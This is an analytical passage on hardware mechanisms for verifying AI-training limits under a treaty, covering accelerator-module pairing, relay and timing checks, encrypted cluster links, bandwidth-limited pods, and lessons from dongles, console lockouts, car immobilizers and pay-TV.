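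Relaying could also corrupt enrolment. If the owner connects a decoy to the regulator's equipment and relays the equipment's challenges to an accelerator elsewhere, the regulator records the wrong device as the module's partner. Enrolment is therefore safest before the owner receives the hardware. For accelerators already in use, inspectors would have to watch enrolment and check for hidden connections.

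Some newer protocols detect relaying by checking that two answers come from the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), one program encrypts a nonce with a key that only software on the same machine can derive. If an attacker passes the request to another genuine machine, that machine derives a different key and the check fails. *Proof of Cloud* combines a processor's attestation with evidence from a TPM in the same chassis, so a report from another computer doesn't match. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own vulnerabilities and, with a physical TPM, a delay of about 550 milliseconds.

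Such protocols detect an answer from the wrong machine. In a relay attack, however, the treaty-breaker forwards messages to the right module, which has all the right keys, so the accelerator needs other evidence that the module is nearby. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal that uses two checks. A standard attestation first establishes that a genuine device exists, and a second check, such as timing the device's replies, establishes that it is in the machine in question.

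### How much distance a delay can hide

The principle behind the ping checks described earlier also applies at short range, where nanoseconds matter because light covers about 0.3 metres in each one. If a device needs at least a time *p* to prepare its answer and the answer arrives after a time *t*, its distance can't be greater than

*d* = *c* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the return journey. If the fastest possible reply takes 0.4 microseconds and the actual reply takes 1.4, the unexplained microsecond allows a distance of up to 150 metres. In ordinary cable, where signals travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, it allows about 100 metres.

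| Unexplained delay | Greatest distance | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres | A module in another city |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres | A module in another building |
| 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 metres | A module in the next rack |
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimetres | A module on a neighbouring board |

Ordinary attestation is too slow to verify short distances. Parno noted that light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM calculated a signature, and that the calculation time varied considerably. A physical fingerprint has the same problem. If the 2.9-second run in Tee and Happel's test varied by 1 percent (an assumed figure), those 29 milliseconds could hide a signal's round trip to a device 4,350 kilometres away.

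Distance-bounding protocols get around this by doing the difficult calculations in advance. The verifier then sends one random bit at a time, and the other device returns a single bit that depends on the bit it received and on a shared secret. A simple circuit can do this in nanoseconds. To reply in time, a distant device would have to guess its answer before the verifier's bit arrived, and each guess is right half the time. Over 40 rounds, the chance of guessing every answer is about one in a trillion.

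The module should time the paired accelerator's replies with its own sealed clock, because the owner supplies the accelerator's clock signal and could slow it down. If the accelerator did the timing and allowed 100 ticks for a reply, halving a 100-megahertz clock would stretch the limit from one microsecond to two, and the module could be another 150 metres away without being detected. With the module doing the timing, it would withhold approval if replies arrived too late, and the accelerator would then stop. The accelerator would need a circuit that answers very quickly, which a manufacturer would probably have to add to a future design.

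An owner who can make the accelerator answer faster than expected can also move it farther away. If the regulator assumes that an answer takes 400 nanoseconds and the owner cuts this to 300, he can move the accelerator about 15 metres without exceeding the limit.

Timing can therefore distinguish buildings much more easily than neighbouring boards. At short range, variation in the electronics affects the timing more than cable length does. A one-gigahertz clock ticks once a nanosecond, so with an uncertainty of ten ticks, the module could be in the next rack. Even a perfect measurement shows only that the module is close, and its sensors could still be attached to the accelerator beside the one it is responding to.

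For a treaty, proximity checks are therefore useful against an owner who moves accelerators to a hidden site, but they would do little against one who keeps the decoys and the real accelerators in the same hall.

### Encrypting the data the accelerator needs

The strongest defence against relaying is to use the session key for the accelerator's work as well as for its approvals. The accelerator would accept instructions and data only if the paired module had encrypted them with that key. The module would check the owner's workload, encrypt it and pass it on.

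The owner could still put the module in another building, but would have to send the entire workload there too. The module would then be examining the real work instead of a decoy's, so its location would hardly matter and the owner would gain nothing from the relay. That is the main protection, but the volume of data also makes a relay expensive. An H100 can exchange up to 77 terabytes over PCIe in ten minutes, while relaying only an approval might take 200 bytes in the same time.

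This makes the module an interlock that a cable can't bypass, because the accelerator rejects any data that arrives by another route. The enclosure then mainly has to protect the module's keys, as with licence checks on the die.

The module must do the encryption itself. If it gave the session key to the server's CPU to save time, the owner might recover the key from the CPU's memory, as the 2025 attacks recovered attestation keys. The owner could then send the accelerator anything until the key expired.

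The accelerator must also have no mode that accepts unencrypted work. Graphcore's prototype had such a mode, and its encryption ran at only a quarter of the H100's PCIe rate. The scale-up links, which bypass PCIe, would need their own protection.

A slower module could encrypt only the instructions that start each calculation and leave most of the data unencrypted. Relayed approvals would still be useless on their own. But the module would have less information about the work, so the owner could more easily disguise forbidden training as permitted work.

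Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks other companies' devices from directly accessing accelerator memory, so NVIDIA might have to change it before an outside module could inspect protected work. They think NVIDIA may need to make that change anyway to support efficient confidential computing across several machines.

### Testing a paired accelerator

NVIDIA or another maker could resolve part of the uncertainty by disclosing whether firmware on a current accelerator can use a unique private key, store a module's public key permanently and refuse unencrypted work. If it can do all three, pairing might be possible on accelerators already in use; otherwise, strong pairing will require new chips.

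Fingerprints need to be tested on many more than 24 accelerators. To show with 95 percent confidence that a different accelerator passes as the enrolled one less than once in 100,000 comparisons, researchers would need about 300,000 comparisons without an error. Testing 24 accelerators provides only 276 different pairs, so researchers would need about 800 accelerators, which provide 319,600. Because the pairs overlap, the real requirement would be somewhat higher. Even at an error rate of one in 100,000, an owner who searched through 100,000 accelerators would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that passed as the missing accelerator.

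In the decisive experiment, a maker would build several dozen accelerators paired with modules and accepting work only under a session key, and independent engineers would try to run forbidden workloads on them. One team would have to leave the modules intact and use only relays and decoys. If that team succeeded, the protocol would have a gap that better enclosures couldn't close. If only the teams that extracted keys succeeded, the cost of each extraction would show how long the pairing could delay a state.

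## Can encrypting the links between accelerators hold back a large training cluster?

A treaty that limits the training of large AI models may not have to stop every accelerator, because no single accelerator can train such a model in a useful time. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's 16,000 H100s did work that would have taken one H100 more than 2,300 years. A regulator could therefore let owners run individual accelerators freely and control only which ones exchange data. Each module would encrypt whatever its accelerator sent, and only modules with the right key could decrypt it.

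A mistake would also do less harm than with an off-switch, because an accelerator that the modules wrongly excluded from a cluster could still work alone.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol for setting up these links:

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each device.
2. Each module picks out the devices that its own accelerator will send to.
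3. The module gets their public keys, either from an outside authority or from a table it already holds.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
6. The recipients' modules decrypt their copies. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

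If accelerator A is approved to send to B and C, an unapproved accelerator D plugged into the same switch might receive every packet, but it can't decrypt them.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators in training often send the same data to many others. If 10,000 accelerators all sent data to each other, they would need 10,000 session keys, compared with about 50 million if each pair had its own. The modules would still have to encrypt about 100 million copies of these keys, since each module would send its key to 9,999 others. Petrie and Aarne expect a central service to reduce this work.

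Sharing keys means that an owner who breaks into B's module can use A's session key, which is stored there, to read A's messages to C or to forge messages that seem to come from A. Petrie and Aarne propose that A occasionally sign a summary of what it has sent, using a private key that no other module has. C could then detect forgeries, but the owner could still read the messages.

### Central approval or a local table

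With central approval, every module needs permission from an outside authority before it sends anything. The authority learns the layout of each cluster before work starts and can refuse permission or limit the data rate and duration. This is useful to a treaty partner, but it also lets the authority block a country's large clusters, which critics of off-switches would dislike for the reasons given earlier.

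A local table of keys works in a data centre with no internet connection. NVIDIA already supports something similar for checking attestation on isolated machines. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the modules' manufacture publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

However, such a table shows only which modules are genuine, and the owner could connect any number of them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on how many others each accelerator may communicate with, which the owner can't raise without a regulator's authorization. This may limit the size of a cluster less than it seems to, because one common way to combine results in training is to pass them around a ring, in which each accelerator communicates only with its two neighbours. A cap of two would therefore permit a ring of 10,000 accelerators.

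The limit has to apply to the whole cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that NICs and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software has information about more of the cluster, but an owner may be able to tamper with it easily. A central authority can count the accelerators in the declared plan. Modules with local tables would have to pass on lists of everything they were connected to, as the interlocks described earlier do with their logs of computation.

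Some switches also complicate encryption because they do part of the calculation. NVIDIA's SHARP, for example, lets a switch add up results from several accelerators and send on the total. The switch can't do this with data encrypted in the ordinary way, so Petrie and Aarne would give it its own module to decrypt the incoming data, add the numbers and encrypt the total. The data would be readable inside the switch, so the switch would need as much physical protection as the accelerators. Operators could instead turn the feature off, but this would slow the cluster somewhat.

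### What encryption costs

The protocol encrypts data with AES-GCM, a widely used method. The sender generates a stream of random-looking bits from the session key and flips every data bit where the stream has a 1. If the data is 1011 and the stream is 0110, the encrypted message is 1101. The recipient generates the same stream and flips the same bits back.

A circuit can prepare the stream before the data arrives, so this step adds almost no delay. The method also produces an authentication code that shows whether anyone has altered the message. The sender can transmit this code separately. The sender must never use the same nonce twice with the same key, because an attacker might then be able to work out secret key material.

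Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100. The encryption processes all data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations a byte. They add half as much again for authentication, making 75. Multiplying this by the data rate and dividing by the H100's 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second gives the share of its computing power that encryption would take:

| Traffic | Data rate | Encryption operations a second | Share of an H100 |
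|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes a second | 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3 terabytes a second | 2.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 gigabytes a second | 9.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.5% |

The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's data rate, which would give 11 percent. Using the PCIe rate of 128 gigabytes a second gives 0.5 percent, the figure Petrie and Aarne state.

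These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and training would not necessarily become 3.4 percent slower. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption, which would then mainly require extra energy and space.

Building circuits that are fast enough may be harder than paying for them. The NICs that Petrie and Aarne describe encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. A Vera Rubin accelerator's scale-up links carry 1.8 terabytes a second in each direction, so encrypting them would take the equivalent of at least 18 of these NICs per accelerator and about 1,300 per rack. It is far easier to build a module that encrypts only scale-out traffic.

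#### Checking a random sample

A module that can't encrypt everything could authenticate a random sample of the traffic. When two modules connect, they privately share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry a fake code that looks the same, so the owner can't tell which blocks he could safely alter. The receiving module then checks a random selection of the genuine codes.

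If one block in 100 had a genuine code and the receiver checked half of those, each forged block would have a 0.5 percent chance of being detected. An owner could probably forge one block undetected, but the chance of forging 1,000 undetected would be 0.7 percent. Large-scale training requires far more data than that, so checking a sample might be enough to expose an unapproved accelerator that sends results into the cluster.

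Petrie and Aarne add several precautions. The encryption circuit should run all the time, because its power use might otherwise reveal which blocks have genuine codes. The module should also respond to a forgery at an unpredictable time, because the owner could otherwise use a spare module to find out which forgeries go unnoticed. Some messages, such as counts of the computation done so far, are important enough to authenticate every time.

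The sampled data remains readable, so an unapproved accelerator could still receive it. Petrie and Aarne also concede that occasional checks make it much harder to work out how secure the whole system is.

### What accelerators already encrypt

The H100 has dedicated AES-GCM circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic for confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne note that this encryption adds some delay. In April 2025 they reported that NVIDIA had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible on the next generation, Blackwell, but had published no details. A month later, O'Gara and colleagues argued that confidential computing across several accelerators would probably need encryption at the NVLink ports too. NVIDIA may therefore have a commercial reason to build much of the hardware that a treaty would need.

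But an owner who wanted to build a forbidden cluster could turn the encryption off. To prevent this, the firmware would have to reject unencrypted data and accept keys only from the module, as with the paired accelerators described earlier.

### Ways around the encrypted links

If only the modules encrypt the links, an owner who openly abandons the treaty can remove them all and build an ordinary, unencrypted network. To hold back a cluster, this design also needs an enclosure or support built into the chips. Without either, it can only help inspectors detect covert cheating.

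An owner might also avoid the encrypted links by sending data over others. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if modules limited NVLink traffic, for example, data could go over PCIe to the CPU and from there to other accelerators. On an H100, this route is about a seventh as fast as NVLink. They suggest adding delay to PCIe as a deterrent, though this might also slow permitted work.

#### A bridge between two clusters

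Bypassing only a few modules may be enough to train one model across clusters declared as separate. In data parallelism, a common form of training, several groups of accelerators each train a copy of the model on different data. Each group calculates gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust the model, and then the groups average them. An owner could declare two groups as separate clusters and secretly pass the averaged gradients between them. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could relay this data.

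*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, contains figures for estimating how few bypassed accelerators two groups would need to exchange gradients. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so its gradients come to about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta's accelerators processed a batch every 6.2 seconds, so exchanging gradients after each batch would take about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A Vera Rubin accelerator has a network interface (NIC) capacity of 200 gigabytes a second. If that rate is available both ways, one bypassed accelerator on each side could in principle carry all the gradients.

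Modules could make bridging harder by questioning data that comes from outside the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all such data. The module would accept the data only if an auditor had inspected it or had seen the same hash a set time before. This would also restrict an owner who splits one large training run into several smaller ones. If each run had to stop at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and its results had to wait three months before entering the next, ten runs totalling 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would involve nine waits, or 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

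### What one isolated rack can do

A module in the NIC doesn't monitor the scale-up links, so a rack of 72 accelerators could train a model without sending any gradients through the module. A passive tap on the scale-out network would also miss the training.

How much this matters depends on how fast the accelerators are. The calculation below starts from the earlier assumption that an H100 delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. A Vera Rubin accelerator has about four times as many transistors as an H100 and seven times its memory rate. The gain in training speed could be larger, because newer accelerators are especially fast at less precise arithmetic, so the table also includes a tenfold gain:

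| Speed of each accelerator | FLOP per rack in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an H100 | 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 11 years |
| 4 times an H100 (assumed) | 9.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 years |
| 10 times an H100 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 months |

An isolated rack could therefore still do a lot of training. At the fastest assumed speed, it would pass the lowest proposed treaty limit, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in 40 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links) in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. One rack of chips, each ten times as fast as an H100, could do the same amount of computation in about five months. The rack's 20.7 terabytes of memory would be enough to train a model with 1.3 trillion parameters, if training takes 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

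The rack is still much too slow to train the largest models. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take even the fastest rack in the table 34 years. So a module in the NIC could still enforce a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or above for a while, if racks couldn't cooperate in some other way.

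That margin will shrink as accelerators get faster, manufacturers connect more of them with scale-up links, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Putting modules on the scale-up links would close this loophole, but they would have to handle much higher data rates.

### Fixed sets and slow links

A simpler rule is to allow fast links only within small groups of accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and report that five include limits on bandwidth or delay.

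O'Gara and colleagues summarise one version, the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. The manufacturer groups accelerators into a pod. Each accelerator accepts fast connections only from others in the same pod, and the pod's links to the outside are slow. The accelerators test for unauthorized changes, such as an extra accelerator or altered firmware, and stop working if they find any. But accelerators in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken ones securely as an open question.

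Scher and Thiergart propose a version for accelerators already in use. It restricts the network equipment instead of the accelerators, so inspectors can check it without seeing code or models. Each pod would have 128 accelerators and a special switch with a fast and a slow setting. Inspections and security cameras would show which setting was in use.

The slow setting has to be fast enough for inference, which means running a finished model, but too slow for training. During inference, a pod mainly receives and sends tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Scher and Thiergart compare the data rates for the largest Llama 3 model:

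| Traffic in or out of a pod of 128 H100s | Data rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients, exchanged after every batch | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Gradients, exchanged 100 times less often and compressed 100-fold | 13.1 megabytes a second |
| Tokens during inference | Up to 85 kilobytes a second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference, so there is a wide range in which to set a limit between them. Even after the 10,000-fold reduction in the second row, an exchange of gradients would take 18 hours at the proposed limit, compared with about 10 minutes of computation, making training roughly 100 times slower.

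The owner could instead split the model so that each pod handled some of its layers, an approach called pipeline parallelism. The pods would exchange intermediate results for each token rather than gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the intermediate results come to 10 kilobytes a token, so the slow link could carry only 12.5 tokens a second. With 100-fold compression, it could carry 1,250 tokens a second, about 1/2,000 of the rate at which Meta trained Llama 3.

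#### Opening the fast link to load a model

At 125 kilobytes a second, loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast link occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. But the owner could also use that opening to exchange gradients. At 400 gigabits a second, transferring 810 gigabytes would take about 16 seconds.

Allowing only incoming data during the opening wouldn't fully solve this, because the slow link could send out 21.6 gigabytes over the previous 48 hours, enough for all the gradients if the owner compressed them about 38-fold. Comparing each incoming file with an approved model would be a better safeguard, because the owner then couldn't load the combined results of forbidden training.

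Pods also need protection against hidden links. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each one in a Faraday cage, a metal barrier that blocks radio signals, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. Their scheme would not stop an owner who openly breaks with the treaty from reconnecting the old cables. They acknowledge this weakness but also see the flexibility as an advantage if the rules later change. Kulp and colleagues' fixed sets would be harder to undo, but manufacturers would have to build them into new accelerators.

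### Training with little communication

Both encrypted clusters and slow links rely on large models normally needing a lot of communication to train. Researchers are trying to reduce that need for commercial reasons, such as combining data centres that are far apart.

One method is to let each group of accelerators train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Scher and Thiergart cite three tests of this idea. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters, exchanging results only once every 500 steps, and it performed about as well as one trained normally. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It did slightly worse than one trained normally with the same computation when the groups exchanged results every 125 steps, and worse still when they exchanged them every 500. Sani and colleagues trained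 a model with 7 billion parameters, but don't appear to have compared the methods at equal computation.

Another method is to compress the gradients. Wang and colleagues made them 117 times smaller without harming the result, though they were fine-tuning an existing model, not training a new one. Scher and Thiergart multiply a 100-fold gain from each method to get their 10,000-fold saving, which they warn is a rough estimate.

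These results don't show that the methods work for the largest models. The biggest model tested is less than a fiftieth the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the results at 1.1 billion parameters suggest that long gaps between exchanges can reduce quality. But the tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are better treated as a minimum for what an owner could do now.

If the savings carried over to large models, the blind spot inside the rack would become much more serious. With batches the size of Meta's, 100 isolated racks of accelerators, each accelerator ten times as fast as an H100, would complete about 435 training steps in ten minutes. If the racks then exchanged 8.1 gigabytes of compressed gradients, each would need a connection of only 108 megabits a second. The racks could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and would pass 10<sup>26</sup> even if the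 method wasted half their work.

At that rate, the owner could bypass the encrypted NICs. An ordinary Ethernet cable carries about a gigabit a second, so the network that technicians use to manage the racks could be fast enough. The modules would have to guard every connection to a rack, including ones that currently seem too slow to matter. The racks could also be in different buildings, each too small for satellites to find reliably.

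### Inference needs fewer links

Running a finished model requires much less communication between accelerators than training it. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that about ten accelerators could hold some of the best models, although a group of around 128 might run them more efficiently. A limit on cluster size would therefore leave most inference unaffected. This suits a treaty that restricts only training, but the limit would do little to enforce restrictions on what finished models do.

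Very small pods could prevent efficient use of the largest models, but only until accelerators gain more memory. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which is too much for a server with eight H100s but would fit in the 864 gigabytes of three Vera Rubin accelerators.

Inference can also contribute to training, because developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s could generate about 8,000 tokens a second, so 100 pods could produce 6 trillion tokens in 90 days without exceeding the proposed limit. The owner would still need a cluster to train on this data, but Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the slow links would hardly delay the owner if generating the data took up most of the total computation.

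Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, falls somewhere in between. Many separate pods can make the attempts and return only text, but they periodically need an updated copy of the model. Sending the full 810 gigabytes over the slow link would take 75 days, so the owner would need to compress the updates or have occasional access to the fast link.

### Testing encryption and slow links on real training runs

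An operator could measure the overhead of encryption by running the same training job with and without it on a cluster of several thousand accelerators. The modules would have to encrypt all traffic at full speed, ideally including traffic on the scale-up links. The test should last several weeks, so that some accelerators fail and the modules have to admit their replacements. Since operators may accept only 1 or 2 percent overhead, the measurements would need to be accurate to well under 1 percent. A separate team could try to connect unapproved accelerators through the management network, the CPUs or a few compromised NICs.

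A second experiment would measure how much training depends on fast links. Researchers would train the same model twice with equal computation, once on an ordinary cluster and once on isolated racks connected at 100 megabits a second. With 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per run, the model could have about 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest in the tests above. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, the two runs would cost about $2.8 million in total.

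If the two models performed equally well, encrypting only the fast links would do little to stop an owner from training across many racks. If the model trained over slow links was much worse, researchers would still have to repeat the comparison as methods improved, because a treaty's limits should depend on the largest successful run over slow links so far.

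## What broken dongles, car immobilizers and cartridge locks show

No AI accelerator in regular use has yet depended on a verification module to run, so evidence on how long such a lock lasts has to come from other products. Software companies, console makers, carmakers and broadcasters have all sold products meant to work only when paired with an approved device. Owners, rivals or thieves defeated most of the well-known locks. A few held for more than a decade, and car immobilizers prevented a great deal of theft despite serious flaws.

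### Locks that owners could cut out

A dongle is a small device that a customer plugs into a computer to prove that they have paid for a program. Makers of expensive professional software depended on dongles for their income, but attackers often didn't need to break the dongle itself. The program checked the dongle's response before continuing, so an attacker could alter the program to continue regardless. Some of these protections lasted days and others years, but once somebody had altered one copy, anyone could run it without a dongle. Later dongles stored or ran part of the program, so the program was incomplete without them.

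A licence check in an accelerator's firmware resembles the check in those programs. But users can change an ordinary program, whereas an accelerator with secure boot should reject altered firmware. The history of dongles is therefore a stronger warning against putting checks in software that the owner controls, such as a server's driver, than against putting them in firmware protected by secure boot.

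Nintendo put a chip in the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) and a partner chip in each cartridge to control who could publish games for the console, which reached American shops in 1985. If the console's chip didn't get the right signals from a cartridge, it kept resetting the console. Rival publishers most wanted to break the lock. According to The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, Atari Games didn't want to accept Nintendo's terms, and in 1989 it got past the lock with its own imitation of the cartridge's chip, called the Rabbit.

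Atari Games, which sold the cartridges under the name Tengen, obtained the blueprints of Nintendo's chip from the U.S. Copyright Office, according to Tedium (2017). Hackaday's *That Time Atari Cracked the Nintendo Entertainment System* (2018) describes how other publishers built circuits that electrically stunned the console's chip and could damage the console. Tengen seems to have considered this method in 1988, but Nicole Express' *The Center Point Can Not Hold* points out that damaged consoles could have made the company liable. Nintendo added protective parts to later consoles, and in 1993 it released a version with no lockout chip.

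Publishers imitated the cartridge's half of the lock because they couldn't open their customers' consoles, but a console's owner had an easier option. NESdev's *CIC lockout chip* explains that the console's chip can be made to behave like the one in a cartridge, and then it never resets the console. The processor that ran the games had no check of its own, which makes the NES the closest precedent for a module that holds an unmodified accelerator in reset. A state that breaks a treaty has the accelerators in its own buildings, so it can attack either half of the lock.

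### Four generations of car keys

An engine immobilizer lets a car start only if it recognises a chip in the driver's key. The car sends a random number, and the chip returns an answer calculated with a secret cryptographic key. If the answer is wrong, the engine's computer blocks the fuel injection, disables the spark plugs and cuts the ignition circuit (Verdult and Garcia, 2015, *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*). Unlike the NES processor, the engine's computer therefore helps enforce the lock.

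Car thieves had the main interest in defeating immobilizers, but academic researchers published the best-documented breaks:

| System | First used | Secret key | Public break | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 1995 | 40 bits | 2005 | An attacker could try every key |
| Hitag2 | 1996 | 48 bits | 2012 | The cipher leaked information about the key |
| Megamos Crypto | By 1998 | 96 bits | 2012, published 2015 | The cipher used only 56 bits of internal memory |
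| DST80 | 2008 | 80 bits | 2020 | Carmakers chose predictable keys |

Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, broke DST40, a system from Texas Instruments. Its 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Sixteen reconfigurable chips could find the right one in under an hour by testing at least 300 million keys a second. At that rate, trying every 128-bit key would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. The researchers then started their own 2005 Ford with an imitation of the chip in its ignition key.

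In 2012, Verdult, Garcia and Balasch showed in *Gone in 360 Seconds* that an attacker could recover the key in less than six minutes from Hitag2, an immobilizer transponder then used in more than 200 car models. They started more than 20 vehicles this way. Carmakers were partly at fault because they had left keys readable or at their default values.

Megamos Crypto had a 96-bit key, but its cipher had only 56 bits of internal memory, so an attacker could search through the states of that memory instead of the keys. This cut the work by a factor of about a trillion. Some carmakers had also set the first 32 bits of every key to zero. Verdult and Garcia got the secret cipher from a software package for locksmiths. They report that researchers have broken all four widely used immobilizer systems that use proprietary ciphers.

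Texas Instruments had meanwhile replaced DST40 with DST80, which has an 80-bit key. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues, 2020) found that Toyota calculated each car's cryptographic key from three constants and information that anyone could read from the chip in the physical key. Kia's and Hyundai's cryptographic keys had only 24 unpredictable bits, or 16.8 million possibilities. The researchers could extract the constants and formulas from the firmware of the cars' immobilizer units.

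Better parts were also slow to reach cars. Wouters, Marin and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, expected to find DST80 in the key of a Tesla Model S. They instead reported in *Fast, Furious and Insecure* in 2019 that the key still used the 40-bit cipher broken in 2005, and that they could clone one in seconds. Verdult and Garcia put the extra cost of a better chip at a dollar or less, in cars that could cost $50,000.

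A treaty's designers could easily avoid the weak ciphers, because standard ones with long keys are free to use. The carmakers' behaviour is more worrying, because they didn't bear most of the cost of a stolen car and chose poor keys even for well-designed chips. Accelerator makers might be equally careless with a check that restricts their own customers, so inspectors would have to examine both the published design and how the maker generates and stores its keys.

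### Theft fell anyway

Immobilizers were useful despite their weak ciphers. A European Union rule adopted in 1995 required them in all new cars from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses this sudden change to separate the device's effect from other influences on car theft. It compares theft rates for cars built before and after the rule, using Dutch records from 1995 to 2008.

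They estimated that immobilizers halved the overall rate of car theft. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version of the study, lowered the estimate to a 40 percent reduction. Both figures account for thieves switching to older cars, which happened on a substantial scale during the first ten years. By the 2016 estimates, preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with a €50 device, at a total cost of €1,700.

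Thieves needed about ten years to find a good way around the car immobilizer. Until then they mostly had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. They eventually learned to reprogram the car's electronics so that the engine started without the original key. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* describes a current version in which thieves use the socket meant for mechanics to register a new key with the car.

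Carmakers can't simply remove the function that pairs new keys with a car, because drivers lose their keys. Pairing schemes for accelerators also have to allow for replacement modules, which is a reason to require the regulator's signature for each new pairing instead of letting a repair tool authorize it.

How well the fall in car theft predicts the effect of modules under a treaty depends on who is trying to defeat them. A car thief works in a hurry on someone else's property, can move on to an easier car, and faces an owner who wants the lock to work. A state that has broken a treaty wants the module to fail, and can keep an accelerator in a laboratory for as long as it likes. The Dutch results are therefore better evidence that modules could deter smugglers, or companies that would cheat only if it were easy, than that they could stop a state. The results also suggest that smugglers and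 such companies would look for accelerators without modules, as thieves looked for older cars. Parts of Australia and Canada required immobilizers in existing cars as well, which leaves thieves fewer cars without them.

### Keyless cars

Many newer cars open and start when the key is nearby. Two thieves can exploit this by relaying radio signals between a car in the street and a key inside the house, so that the car responds as if the key were next to it. *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) demonstrated the attack on 10 models from 8 manufacturers. Better encryption can't prevent it, because the thieves' equipment only carries the genuine messages farther.

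Carmakers responded slowly. A 2023 list from ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, showed that only 24 of 501 tested models, or 5 percent, were well protected. All 24 used ultra-wideband radio, which lets the car calculate the key's distance from the signal's travel time. Motor1 later reported ADAC's figure as 9 percent of more than 700 models, and in 2026 Help Net Security reported about 15 percent of more than 800.

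These totals still include old models, so they understate recent progress. If about 120 of 800 models were protected in 2026, then about 96 of the roughly 300 models added since the earlier list were protected. That is nearly a third, which is still a poor record fifteen years after the demonstration.

Help Net Security also reports that 59 percent of the passenger cars stolen in the Netherlands in 2025 had keyless entry. That doesn't show how much relaying contributed, because the share of all Dutch cars with keyless entry is missing, and thieves can steal these cars without relaying.

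Carmakers could fix the problem with new radio hardware because the owner of the car and key wants an accurate measurement, and a thief can interfere only with the signals between the two devices. An accelerator's owner physically controls both the accelerator and the verification module, and may want to falsify the measurement. The ADAC results support using timing checks against an outsider, but they don't show that these checks would work against the owner.

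### Pay television

Pay-TV broadcasters encrypt their channels and give each subscriber a card that supplies the decryption keys. Viewers who didn't want to pay had a motive to defeat this system, and so did criminals who could undercut the broadcaster. Some early cards were so weakly protected that pirates could copy them. In card sharing, one genuine card decrypts the short-lived keys and a server sends them over the internet to other viewers, so nobody has to copy the card. The keys are tiny compared with the video, so a single subscription can serve a large audience. Broadcasters have replaced cards and paired them with particular receivers, but card sharing has survived many of these changes.

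The older Common Interface system also left a gap inside the television. Its plug-in module decrypted the channel and passed the picture to the television unencrypted, so another device in the same socket could record it. CI Plus, introduced in the late 2000s, makes the module and the television authenticate each other and encrypts the link between them. This closed the gap but did not by itself stop a card from serving other viewers.

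Card sharing illustrates why an accelerator's module should encrypt the workload instead of only sending approvals, which are as easy to pass on as television keys. CI Plus also shows that a mass-market product can encrypt the link between a separate module and its host at television data rates.

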